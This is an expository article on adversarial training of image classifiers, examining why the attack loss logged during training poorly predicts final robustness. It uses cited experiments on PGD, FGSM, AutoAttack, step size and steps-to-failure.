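# Why Attack Loss Is a Poor Indicator of Final Robustness in Adversarial Training

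## Adversarial training and the quantities it reports

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier resistant to small, deliberate changes in its inputs. At each training step, an algorithm called an attack alters the inputs to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier then learns from the altered inputs under their original labels. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the changes can be too small for a person to notice. The loss that the attack reaches, called the attack loss, is available at every training step without extra computation, but it is a poor measure of progress because training runs with almost the same attack loss can end with clearly different robustness.

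An adversarial example is an altered input that makes the model err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that such inputs take little computation to make. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they let each pixel change by up to a quarter of its full range, and an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they trained the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and altered digits, the error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9%.

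### The min-max objective

The usual mathematical form of the method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an input with correct label $y$, $D$ is the data distribution, $L$ is the loss and $\delta$ is the perturbation the attack adds to the input. The condition under the max limits how much each pixel may change. The usual example in this literature is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attack can change a pixel with the value 100 to anything from 92 to 108, and it can change all the pixels at once.

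The max inside the brackets is the inner maximisation, or the attack, which holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation that increases the loss most. The min is the outer minimisation, which holds the perturbed inputs fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss on them. Training alternates between the two, batch by batch.

The worst perturbation shifts whenever the weights do, so this alternation might not make progress on the whole objective. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, if the attack has found a true maximiser, the gradient of the loss at that point gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. Mądry and colleagues concede that these assumptions fail for real networks, which have kinks and whose attacks find only approximate maximisers. They justify the method empirically, because the loss on the perturbed training inputs fell steadily when they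 tried it.

### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. If the loss were linear in the input, the most damaging change under a per-pixel limit would be to move every pixel the full distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, which is what the formula does. The result is exactly the worst case for logistic regression but an approximation for a deep network, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

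Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ back to the nearest edge of the allowed range. The procedure performs gradient ascent on the loss, despite the "descent" in its name. The user must choose $\epsilon$, the step size $\alpha$, the number of steps and the starting point.

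These choices interact. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2/255 from a random point inside the allowed range. Four such steps move a pixel from its original value to the limit, but a pixel that starts at one extreme needs eight to reach the other, so seven are just too few to cross the range. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) follows the later practice of using ten steps of 2/255, which is enough. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training attacks compromise between strength and computation. The paper estimates that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

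The random start matters because the loss can have several peaks within the allowed range. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example with one input dimension, three classes and a linear classifier. The attack's loss rises towards both ends of the range, but the classifier errs only at the left end. An attack that starts in the right half ends up at the right end and misses the error. Half of all random starts fail this way, and two independent starts find the error only 75% of the time. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from using several starts per batch during training, because each image gets a new random start every time it is used.

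### Loss, margin and robust accuracy

A classifier gives each class $j$ a score $z_j$, called a logit. What the attack would ideally maximise is the error itself, but an input is either misclassified or not, and a quantity that jumps between two values offers no gradient to follow. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes, practice replaces the error with a smooth surrogate loss in both the attack and the weight update. The standard surrogate is cross-entropy:

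$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.30.

The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, $z_y - \max_{j\ne y} z_j$. It reflects the model's decision more directly, because it is negative exactly when the model misclassifies the input. Some papers, including Gowal et al., use the opposite sign so that an attack can maximise it like any other loss.

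Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated evaluation attack, and it depends on which attack is used. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used to train it, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Gowal and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of the group's public CIFAR-10 model to 44.03% with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. An attack that misses the worst perturbation overstates robust accuracy and understates the loss, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

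*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning, to make such numbers comparable. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximizing cross-entropy and the other a rescaled logit margin. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

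AutoAttack has since become the standard test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on it, and invites attacks tailored to particular models when AutoAttack may overestimate their robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at 8/255 reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images.

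### Four quantities under one name

Papers use "adversarial loss" for at least four different things.

- The training attack's loss on training data. This is the number in the training log, and the one that the weight update pushes down.
- An attack's loss on test data. The attack may well be the same; the images are ones the model has not learned from.
- A stronger attack's loss on the same model and the same data, where "stronger" may mean more steps, more random starts or a better choice of step size.
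- The worst-case loss, which is the true maximum over all allowed perturbations. This is the quantity inside the brackets of the min-max objective.

Only the worst-case loss is directly connected to security, and nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain that the loss under an attack is a downwardly biased estimate of it, because any attack finds at most the maximum loss and usually less. A larger test set does not remove this bias, whereas ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, so its error shrinks as the test set grows. They call the gap between the worst-case loss and the attack's loss the model's obscurity to that attack.

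A stronger attack shows that part of the gap is real. Croce and Hein attacked 1,000 test images on robust models from two research groups, running PGD (with a momentum term) for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes. PGD's loss tended to level off below the loss that their self-adjusting version reached on the same models and images.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the defence. Uesato and colleagues used a stronger attack to re-test PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 75% to below 10%. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues started at 47%, and the stronger attack barely lowered its accuracy. PixelDefend had looked far more robust in the original evaluations. The result also supports adversarial training with PGD, where the hidden part of the gap is usually modest, as far as known attacks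 can show.

The term "adversarial loss" has been ambiguous since the founding paper, in which Mądry and colleagues use it both for the value of the inner maximisation and for the cross-entropy that PGD reached on their training images. Bartoldson and colleagues use it for the TRADES loss on test images after 40 steps of PGD. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. A reader has to check the attack, the data and the formula before comparing an "adversarial loss" across papers.

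### Why the loss was expected to indicate robustness

The expectation was reasonable because attack loss is the quantity that training minimises. Mądry and colleagues also pointed out that if the worst-case loss is nearly vanishing, the model is "perfectly robust to attacks specified by our attack model". When the maximum loss over the allowed range is near zero for an input, no attack in that range can succeed on it. An average near zero across inputs means that attacks can succeed on very few of them, since every misclassified input adds at least 0.69 to the sum.

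They also had grounds for thinking that PGD came close to the maximum, because restarts from many random points ended at similar loss values. This made it easy to read the training curve as a robustness curve, and they did so in the caption to their plot of falling attack loss on training images, where they concluded that the procedure is "producing an increasingly robust classifier".

But the guarantee holds only if the loss is the worst-case loss and is nearly zero, and real training meets neither condition. The log records the loss under one attack that is practical to run during training. The loss on unseen images also stays well above zero, since even the best model on the leaderboard misclassifies about a quarter of the test set under AutoAttack.

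On training images the loss can come very close to zero, and this is where the reading goes most visibly wrong. A later version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives the final training losses for CIFAR-10 networks of two widths, next to their test accuracy under PGD:

| Training attack | Network | Training attack's loss on training data | Test accuracy under PGD |
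|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Standard | 0.0115 | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Ten times wider | 0.00557 | 0.0% |
| PGD | Standard | 1.11 | 43.7% |
| PGD | Ten times wider | 0.0218 | 45.8% |

The networks trained with FGSM have the lowest losses in the table but no robustness to PGD, because their near-zero loss is far below the worst-case loss. Of the two networks trained with PGD, the wider one has a training loss about fifty times lower, but its accuracy against PGD is only 2.1 percentage points higher. This is mostly because the loss is measured on the training images, while the guarantee concerns the whole distribution. A large network can fit its training images, including their perturbations, without becoming equally reliable on new ones.

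These comparisons could seem unfair to attack loss, since they involve different attacks or networks of different sizes. A practitioner would more likely compare two runs with the same architecture, data and $\epsilon$ but some detail of the training attack changed. Even if both runs end with the same attack loss, their robustness can differ, because attack loss is only a lower bound on a model's worst-case loss on the training data. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma et al., 2019) tested this kind of comparison on CIFAR-10, changing only the step size of the training attack. The finished models differed in robustness even though their loss distributions in the last epoch were almost the same.

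## Training settings with the same attack loss and different robustness

The step-size comparison was half of an experiment by Wang, Ma and colleagues. In one group of CIFAR-10 models, the training attack always took 20 steps, and the step size ranged from $\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/8$ (8/255 to 1/255 at the usual limit). In the other group, the step size stayed at $\epsilon/6$ and the number of steps ranged from 10 to 40. The paper's standard CIFAR-10 model is a small eight-layer network trained for 120 epochs (passes through the training images).

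They measured robustness by attacking each finished model on test images with every attack in its group. A model trained with steps of $\epsilon/8$ was therefore also tested against attacks with much larger steps, so it could not score well merely by resisting the attack used in its training. They measured the loss on the adversarial examples generated in the last epoch of training and plotted its distribution.

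In the step-size group, the models trained with steps of $\epsilon/2$ or $\epsilon/4$ were the most robust against every test attack and the model trained with $\epsilon/8$ was the least robust, although their loss distributions were almost the same. The loss distributions in the step-count group were also almost the same, but those models were about equally robust. It was therefore impossible to tell from the loss alone which group contained the weaker models. The distributions of FOSC, which measures how far an attack is from convergence, differed in the step-size group but not in the step-count group.

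Wang, Ma and colleagues show the accuracies in a figure but don't state the size of the gap in their text. They also don't mention repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap could be due to chance. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives a rough idea of the noise. It reports a robust accuracy of 50.80% for its standard CIFAR-10 setting, with a spread of 0.23 percentage points. If results for smaller networks vary by a similar amount, a gap of a percentage point or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

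### How far the steps can reach

Large steps make an attack coarse. After a pixel hits the edge of its allowed range, steps of the full $\epsilon$ let it take only three values (the two edges and its original value), while steps of $\epsilon/8$ let it take 17. But with small steps, the attack may run out of steps before it gets where the gradient leads. Twenty steps of $\epsilon/8$ cover $2.5\epsilon$, which is enough to cross the allowed range of $2\epsilon$ but leaves only $0.5\epsilon$ to spare if the gradient changes direction on the way.

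This makes the paper's inconsistency about the number of steps important. The caption of the results figure gives 20 steps for the whole step-size group, but a later passage describes the best and worst of these models, $\epsilon/4$ and $\epsilon/8$, as trained with 10 steps. Ten steps cover $2.5\epsilon$ at a step size of $\epsilon/4$ but only $1.25\epsilon$ at $\epsilon/8$. After a random start, a pixel's distance from the edge it should move to is uniformly distributed between 0 and $2\epsilon$, so with ten steps of $\epsilon/8$ it reaches that edge in only 62.5% of cases, even if its gradient never changes sign.

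If the 10-step description is correct, the worst model trained against an attack that often could not reach the edge of the allowed range, which is enough to explain its low robustness. If the caption is correct, the result is more surprising. In the step-count group, ten steps of $\epsilon/6$ bring a pixel to the edge in 83% of cases, and the model trained that way was about as robust as those trained with more steps, which suggests that falling slightly short does little harm. Either way, the attack loss did not indicate that one of the models was weaker.

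### What matching distributions rule out

Two models can have the same average attack loss but different accuracy on attacked images. For example, one ten-class model might have a loss of 1.5 on every attacked image, while another has a loss of 0.1 on half the images and 2.9 on the other half. Both average 1.5. The second model classifies exactly half of the images correctly, because a loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half of the probability, and a loss above 2.30 means that it has less than a tenth, so some other class must have a higher probability. The first model's accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, because a loss of 1.5 gives the correct class a probability of 22%, which may or may not be the highest.

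Wang, Ma and colleagues compared whole loss distributions, so this kind of averaging cannot explain their result. If two models have the same loss distribution, their accuracy on those same attacked images can differ only because of images with losses between 0.69 and 2.30. That range is wide enough to allow a difference in accuracy, but its width doesn't determine how often cross-entropy misjudges the images in it.

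The match between the loss curves was judged by eye. The paper smooths the losses, which can blur small differences, and gives no numerical distance between the curves. Curves that differ by 0.1 might look "almost the same" on a plot whose axis covers several units of loss.

### Each model measured with its own attack

A more serious difficulty is that each model's loss comes from its own training attack on training images, while its robustness comes from a shared set of attacks on test images. Two models can therefore have the same loss for different reasons.

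Two models could both have an attack loss of 1.5 in training, while a stronger attack on the same training images reaches 1.6 on one model and 2.0 on the other. The training attack would then have come within 0.1 of the stronger attack's loss on the first model, but fallen at least 0.5 short of the highest possible loss on the second. Equal training losses therefore don't show that the models are equally robust, because the training attacks may differ in how well they find high losses.

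*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) shows the same problem in accuracy instead of loss. It compares the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, trained with seven steps of 2/255, to a model trained with two steps of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean test images and under PGD attacks of increasing length.

| Training attack | Clean | 2 steps of 8/255 | 7 steps of 2/255 | 20 steps of 2/255 | 100 steps of 2/255 |
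|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps of 2/255 | 88.0 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 47.2 |
| 2 steps of 8/255 | 88.2 | 53.2 | 50.5 | 46.7 | 46.2 |

The model trained with two steps looks better when judged by its own training attack, at 53.2% compared with 51.2%, but it is one point worse under the 100-step attack. Wang and Zhang conclude from the table that the models are about equally robust and that a stronger training attack does not necessarily give a more robust model. That is fair for a one-point gap, but the ranking still reverses when both models are tested with the same strong attack.

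How much a weak attack misses depends on the shape of the loss around each image. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures this shape with a number $\gamma$. It is the largest difference, anywhere in the allowed range, between the actual loss and the loss that a straight-line extension of the gradient at the original image would predict. FGSM finds the perturbation that maximises the straight-line prediction, so $\gamma$ limits how much it can miss. Write $\ell$ for the straight-line prediction, $\delta^*$ for the worst perturbation and $\delta_F$ for the one that FGSM finds:

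$$L(x+\delta^*) \;\le\; \ell(\delta^*)+\gamma \;\le\; \ell(\delta_F)+\gamma \;\le\; L(x+\delta_F)+2\gamma$$

The worst-case loss is thus at most $2\gamma$ above the loss that FGSM reaches. For wide CIFAR-10 networks trained with four or more PGD steps, $\gamma$ on the training images was around 0.1, so even this single-step attack comes within roughly 0.2 of the maximum loss. For networks trained with one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

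Wang, Ma and colleagues trained all the models in their experiment with at least ten steps. If their small network behaved like the wide one, a hidden gap of 0.1 or 0.2 would not be surprising, but a gap of 0.5 would be. Using each model's own attack may therefore explain part of the result, but probably not a large difference in robustness by itself. The switch from training to test images could also explain part of the result, since models can differ in how well their robustness carries over to new data.

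Wang, Ma and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations using the attacks they already had. They tested the accuracy of every model under every attack, but did not report the loss for each of these combinations. If the losses on training images had differed under a common strong attack, the training attacks would be at fault. If those losses had been equal but the losses on test images had differed, the problem would be generalisation. If the losses had been equal on test images too, but accuracy had differed, the loss itself would be a poor guide to errors.

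Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum at step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$ on many published models. A step size of $\epsilon/4$ was slightly better on average, but the best setting varied from model to model. Running the same attack with one fixed step size on every model can therefore overstate the robustness of one model relative to the others. The fairest comparison uses the highest loss that any of several attacks reaches on each image.

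### A comparison at two perturbation limits

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) avoids two of these problems by measuring the loss on test images and attacking every model in the same way. Durgule trained three models, each with two convolutional layers and one linear layer, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One model trained on clean images. The other two trained on an equal mixture of clean loss and loss under 20-step PGD, one with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and one with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is about 25/255.

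Durgule measured robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images under 20-step PGD with three random starts, and counted an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly after all three attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

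Durgule measured the loss at each step of the attack from a single random start, on 3,000 test images per model that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The mean loss curves of the two adversarially trained models were close throughout and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with the accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, nearly 60 points apart, and concludes that the mean loss does not reliably separate strong models from weak ones.

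The loss curves come from attacks with a limit of 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks with a limit of 0.2, so the contrast between them does not hold up. At 0.1, the two models have robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, only 2.3 points apart, so similar losses go with similar accuracies. At 0.2, the model trained at 0.1 misclassifies more than 91% of the test images. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so the model's average loss under that attack must be at least 0.63, well above either model's loss at 0.1. Loss curves recorded at 0.2 would probably have shown this drop in robustness. Durgule also recorded attacks at 0.2 but presents the loss curves only for 0.1.

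A smaller mismatch remains at 0.1. Durgule appears to list the two losses in order of training limit. If so, 0.440 is the loss of the model trained at 0.2, and the loss ranks the two models in the wrong order, because that model is more robust. Its advantage is even larger on the images used for the loss curves. If every clean image that a model misclassifies also counts as a failure under attack, the model trained at 0.1 resists the attack on about 85% of the images it initially classifies correctly, and the model trained at 0.2 on about 89%.

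This is still weak support for the finding of Wang, Ma and colleagues. The two Fashion-MNIST models were trained for different perturbation limits, so they had different objectives, and a model trained against larger changes may be less confident in its correct answers. The study also covers only one small network on one easy dataset, a limitation Durgule acknowledges. It is better read as a warning that loss at one perturbation limit can be a poor indicator of robustness at another, rather than as a replication of the step-size result.

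### Counting the steps until the attack succeeds

Durgule found that the models were more clearly separated by steps-to-failure, the first attack step at which a model's prediction becomes wrong. At the 0.1 limit, the clean-trained model mostly failed after the first step. The model trained at 0.1 had failures spread over many steps, and the model trained at 0.2 withstood the whole attack on a large share of images.

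Some of this advantage comes from how the chart is constructed. The last bar shows the images that survive all 20 steps, and its height is the robust accuracy under that attack on the selected images, so models with different robust accuracy will have different charts. The accuracies in the table also imply that about 85% of the images should survive on the model trained at 0.1, so at this limit the two distributions should look more alike than Durgule's description suggests.

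*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) already used steps-to-failure as a training signal. For each image, it counts the PGD steps at which the model still classifies the image correctly. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) explains, the method gives larger weights to images with low counts, on the assumption that they lie close to the decision boundary. All images get equal weight early in training because the boundary is not yet meaningful.

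That assumption is open to the same objection as attack loss. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) followed PGD on one image for up to 50 steps. The loss stopped rising at about the 14th step with the image still correctly classified, so the image got the maximum count of 50 and looked very robust. A version of PGD with momentum and a step size chosen anew at each step took a very similar path at first, but its loss kept rising and it fooled the model at the 15th step. The image was therefore not robust, and its count of 50 came from a stalled attack.

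They also object that the count takes few values, so under a ten-step attack, safe images get the same maximum count of ten as images that the attack only just failed to flip. Weighting images by this count, which comes from PGD, also produced an advantage specific to PGD. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the method beat ordinary adversarial training under 100-step PGD but fell well below it under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy.

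When two images are the same distance from the decision boundary, *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) treats the one that needs fewer attack steps as more vulnerable. The step counts can differ because an attack seldom moves in a straight line. Counting steps is a reasonable way to measure how easily a particular attack succeeds. For comparing models, it has the same weakness as the loss, because a poor attack makes a model look more robust than it is by either measure.

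### Evidence from studies that report only robustness

Several other studies vary the training attack and measure the resulting robustness but don't report the attack loss. They can confirm that the attack settings affect robustness, but not that settings with the same attack loss can produce different robustness.

*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) comes closest to the step-size comparison. On MNIST, it replaces the constant step size of ten-step PGD with one that starts large at each step and shrinks until it meets a set condition. Training with this attack raised robust accuracy under ordinary PGD from 87.33% to 88.71%. When used to test the model trained with ordinary PGD, the attack also found errors that ordinary PGD had missed, lowering measured accuracy from 87.33% to 86.09%.

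Step size also affects robustness in single-step training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) varied it from 1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$, using three runs per setting. Robust accuracy increased with step size up to a step of 10/255. Larger steps either brought no further benefit or made the model prone to overfitting to the attack.

The results for the number of attack steps are less consistent. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 33.48% after training with one step, 47.75% with two, 47.91% with four, 50.05% with eight, 50.80% with ten and 51.31% with sixteen. The step size shrank as the number of steps grew, to a minimum of about 1.8/255, so the models differ in more than step count. The small gain from ten steps to sixteen fits Wang, Ma and colleagues' finding that further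 steps add little once the attack can cross the perturbation range. The 2.3-point gain from two steps to eight is larger than the one-point difference Wang and Zhang found between two steps and seven.

Training settings with different attack losses may also produce equal robustness. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) studies a training attack that stops a set number of steps after it first fools the model. Allowing more than two extra steps no longer raised robust accuracy for either network tested, but it kept lowering accuracy on clean images. An attack that stops earlier will usually reach a lower loss on the same model. If that difference persisted to the end of training, models with clearly different attack losses would have had about the same robustness. Confirming this would require a record of the losses.

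There appears to be no independent repeat of the step-size experiment that reports both loss and robustness. Several groups have reported evidence that the training attack affects robustness, but only one paper supports the claim that the loss distributions stay almost the same. A repeat should take little compute and effort because the network is small and the 2019 paper's code is public, although the code depends on old versions of Python and TensorFlow. To settle the matter, a repeat would need several runs per setting and would have to report the loss of every model under every attack, on both training and test images.

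## How the loss rises, levels off and varies between examples during an attack

The losses compared so far were measured after the last step of an attack, but most of the damage happens in the first few steps. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with seven-step PGD at a perturbation limit of 8/255. After each step, they measured the model's accuracy and the share of pixels whose change had reached that limit.

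| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 65.5 | 52.8 | 46.7 | 44.9 | 43.8 | 43.4 | 43.2 |
| Pixels at the limit (%) | 31.7 | 52.5 | 74.5 | 78.1 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

Accuracy falls by almost 19 points between the first step and the third, but by only about 3.5 points over the remaining four. The loss also levels off. Mądry and colleagues saw this after a small number of steps on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in Durgule's Fashion-MNIST attacks it happened before the 20th step at both perturbation limits.

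### Why the loss stops rising

The loss levels off partly because pixels reach the limits of their allowed range. If a pixel is already at its upper limit and the gradient still points upwards, the next step moves it past the limit and the projection moves it back. As more pixels reach the limit that the gradient points towards, less of the image can still change. Once every pixel is at that limit, further steps leave the image unchanged and the loss stays exactly constant.

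Yang and colleagues prove a related bound for a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, in which the gain from a step is at most proportional to how far the perturbation moves. They conclude that larger movements lead to larger gains, but an upper bound only shows that small movements can't produce large gains. Their alternative to PGD, which uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign, leaves only 70.6% of pixels at the limit after seven steps, yet accuracy is slightly lower than under PGD (42.9% compared with 43.2%). This suggests that having many pixels at the limit is a common result of a strong attack rather than the cause of its strength.

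PGD can also overshoot when the best value for a pixel lies inside the allowed range rather than at its edge. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel changes by $0.1\epsilon$, and the attack takes steps of $\epsilon/4$. Starting from no change, the first step takes the pixel to $0.25\epsilon$, which is past the peak. The gradient now points down, so the next step takes the pixel back to zero, and the cycle repeats. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps don't shrink as the pixel nears the peak. A step of $\epsilon/8$ would have brought the pixel to $0.125\epsilon$, much closer to the best value.

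When many pixels oscillate at once, the loss can fall as well as rise. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) reports the same problem in attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, although these attacks lower a loss instead of raising it. On five samples, the loss under fixed-step attacks began to swing after 100 to 200 steps, and the attack alternated between success and failure. Shrinking the step size over time reduced the swings. The loss after the last step may therefore be worse for the attacker than an earlier one, so it makes sense to keep the best perturbation found rather than the final one.

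Croce and Hein's version of PGD adjusts its step size during the attack. It starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. When they allowed more total steps, the loss rose more slowly at first because the attack spent longer exploring with large steps, but it ended higher. *WITCHcraft* (2019) instead draws step sizes at random. On a robust MNIST model, every tested version of this attack lowered accuracy further than PGD did with any of the fixed step sizes. A flat loss curve shows that an attack has stopped making progress with its current settings, but a different way of choosing the steps may still find a higher loss.

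Extra steps can also gain little because they repeat earlier ones. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) studies an attack that makes this repetition easy to measure. At each step, the Frank–Wolfe attack uses the gradient's signs to choose a corner of the allowed range, where every pixel is at one of its limits, and moves the perturbation towards it. The perturbation is always a weighted average of the corners chosen so far. If the signs never change, every step chooses the same corner, which FGSM would have found in one step. If they change, some of the movements cancel and the perturbation ends up shorter.

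They measure this with the ratio of the perturbation's length to its maximum possible length, $\|\delta\|_2/(\epsilon\sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For example, if two equally weighted steps agree on 90% of the signs, the other 10% cancel and the ratio is $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95. They prove that when the ratio is close to 1, the early perturbations were already close to the final one. On CIFAR-10, 20-step attacks produced perturbations close to the maximum length on adversarially trained networks of three architectures, but not on ordinary networks. The ratio is less informative for PGD because large PGD steps push pixels to their limits anyway.

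Durgule measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive PGD steps, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the model trained at a limit of 0.1 and only 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2, although the second model was more robust. Robust models therefore don't always have steady gradients, at least on this small network. The two attacks also took quite different paths to similar mean losses, so the height at which a loss curve flattens is weak evidence of the path the attack took.

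### The distance an attack can cover

An attack might also stop short because it has too few steps. In general, if the gradient's sign never changes, $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ from a random start bring this share of pixels to the edge that the gradient favours:

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{K\alpha}{2\epsilon}\right)$$

| Attack | Distance covered | Share of pixels that reach the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of $\epsilon/6$ | $1.67\epsilon$ | 83% |
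| 12 steps of $\epsilon/6$ | $2\epsilon$ | 100% |
| 20 steps of $\epsilon/8$ | $2.5\epsilon$ | 100% |
| 7 steps of $\epsilon/4$ (Mądry et al., CIFAR-10) | $1.75\epsilon$ | 87.5% |
| 40 steps of $\epsilon/30$ (Mądry et al., MNIST) | $1.33\epsilon$ | 67% |

Wang, Ma and colleagues use the 12-step figure to explain why more steps of $\epsilon/6$ added little or no robustness in their experiment. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) applies the same reasoning to MNIST and sets the step size to $2\epsilon/40$, so that every pixel can reach every allowed value in 40 steps. The 67% in the table overstates the problem on MNIST, because most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white and can change in only one direction, so their range is $\epsilon$ wide.

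PGD can be weaker than FGSM when its steps together can't change the input enough. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found this with classifiers of cybersecurity data, where ten-step PGD grew stronger as the step size rose from 0.005 to 0.10 and overtook FGSM only at around 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.1, while FGSM changes it by the full $\epsilon$ in one step.

If the models in the step-size comparison did train with 20 steps, steps of $\epsilon/8$ could still cross the whole range, so an inability to cross it does not explain why they produced the least robust model. But smaller steps leave less room for error. A pixel that starts at the wrong edge needs 16 steps of $\epsilon/8$ to cross, and each step in the wrong direction takes another to undo, so it can make at most two wrong steps and still cross within 20. With steps of $\epsilon/4$, it can make six.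 This could matter if gradients often change sign during the attack, but nobody appears to have counted how often they did in these models.

### Many restarts on one image

A single attack run would be a poor guide to the worst case if its final loss depended heavily on where it started. Mądry and colleagues tested for this dependence on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They ran PGD 20 times on the same image, each time from a new random point in the allowed range. The loss rose along similar curves and levelled off at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10. They then ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers.

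The perturbations were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed range would be on average, and the angles between them were close to 90°. When every pixel is at a limit of that range, an angle of 90° means that two perturbations push half the pixels in the same direction and half in opposite directions. Along a straight line between two of these maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

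One possible reason such different perturbations raise the loss by almost the same amount is that many pixels hardly affect it. The final perturbations of those pixels would depend mostly on the random start, while the few pixels that matter would end up with similar perturbations each time. This would also help reconcile the wide angles with the steady gradient signs that Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found on robust networks. Neither paper tests this explanation.

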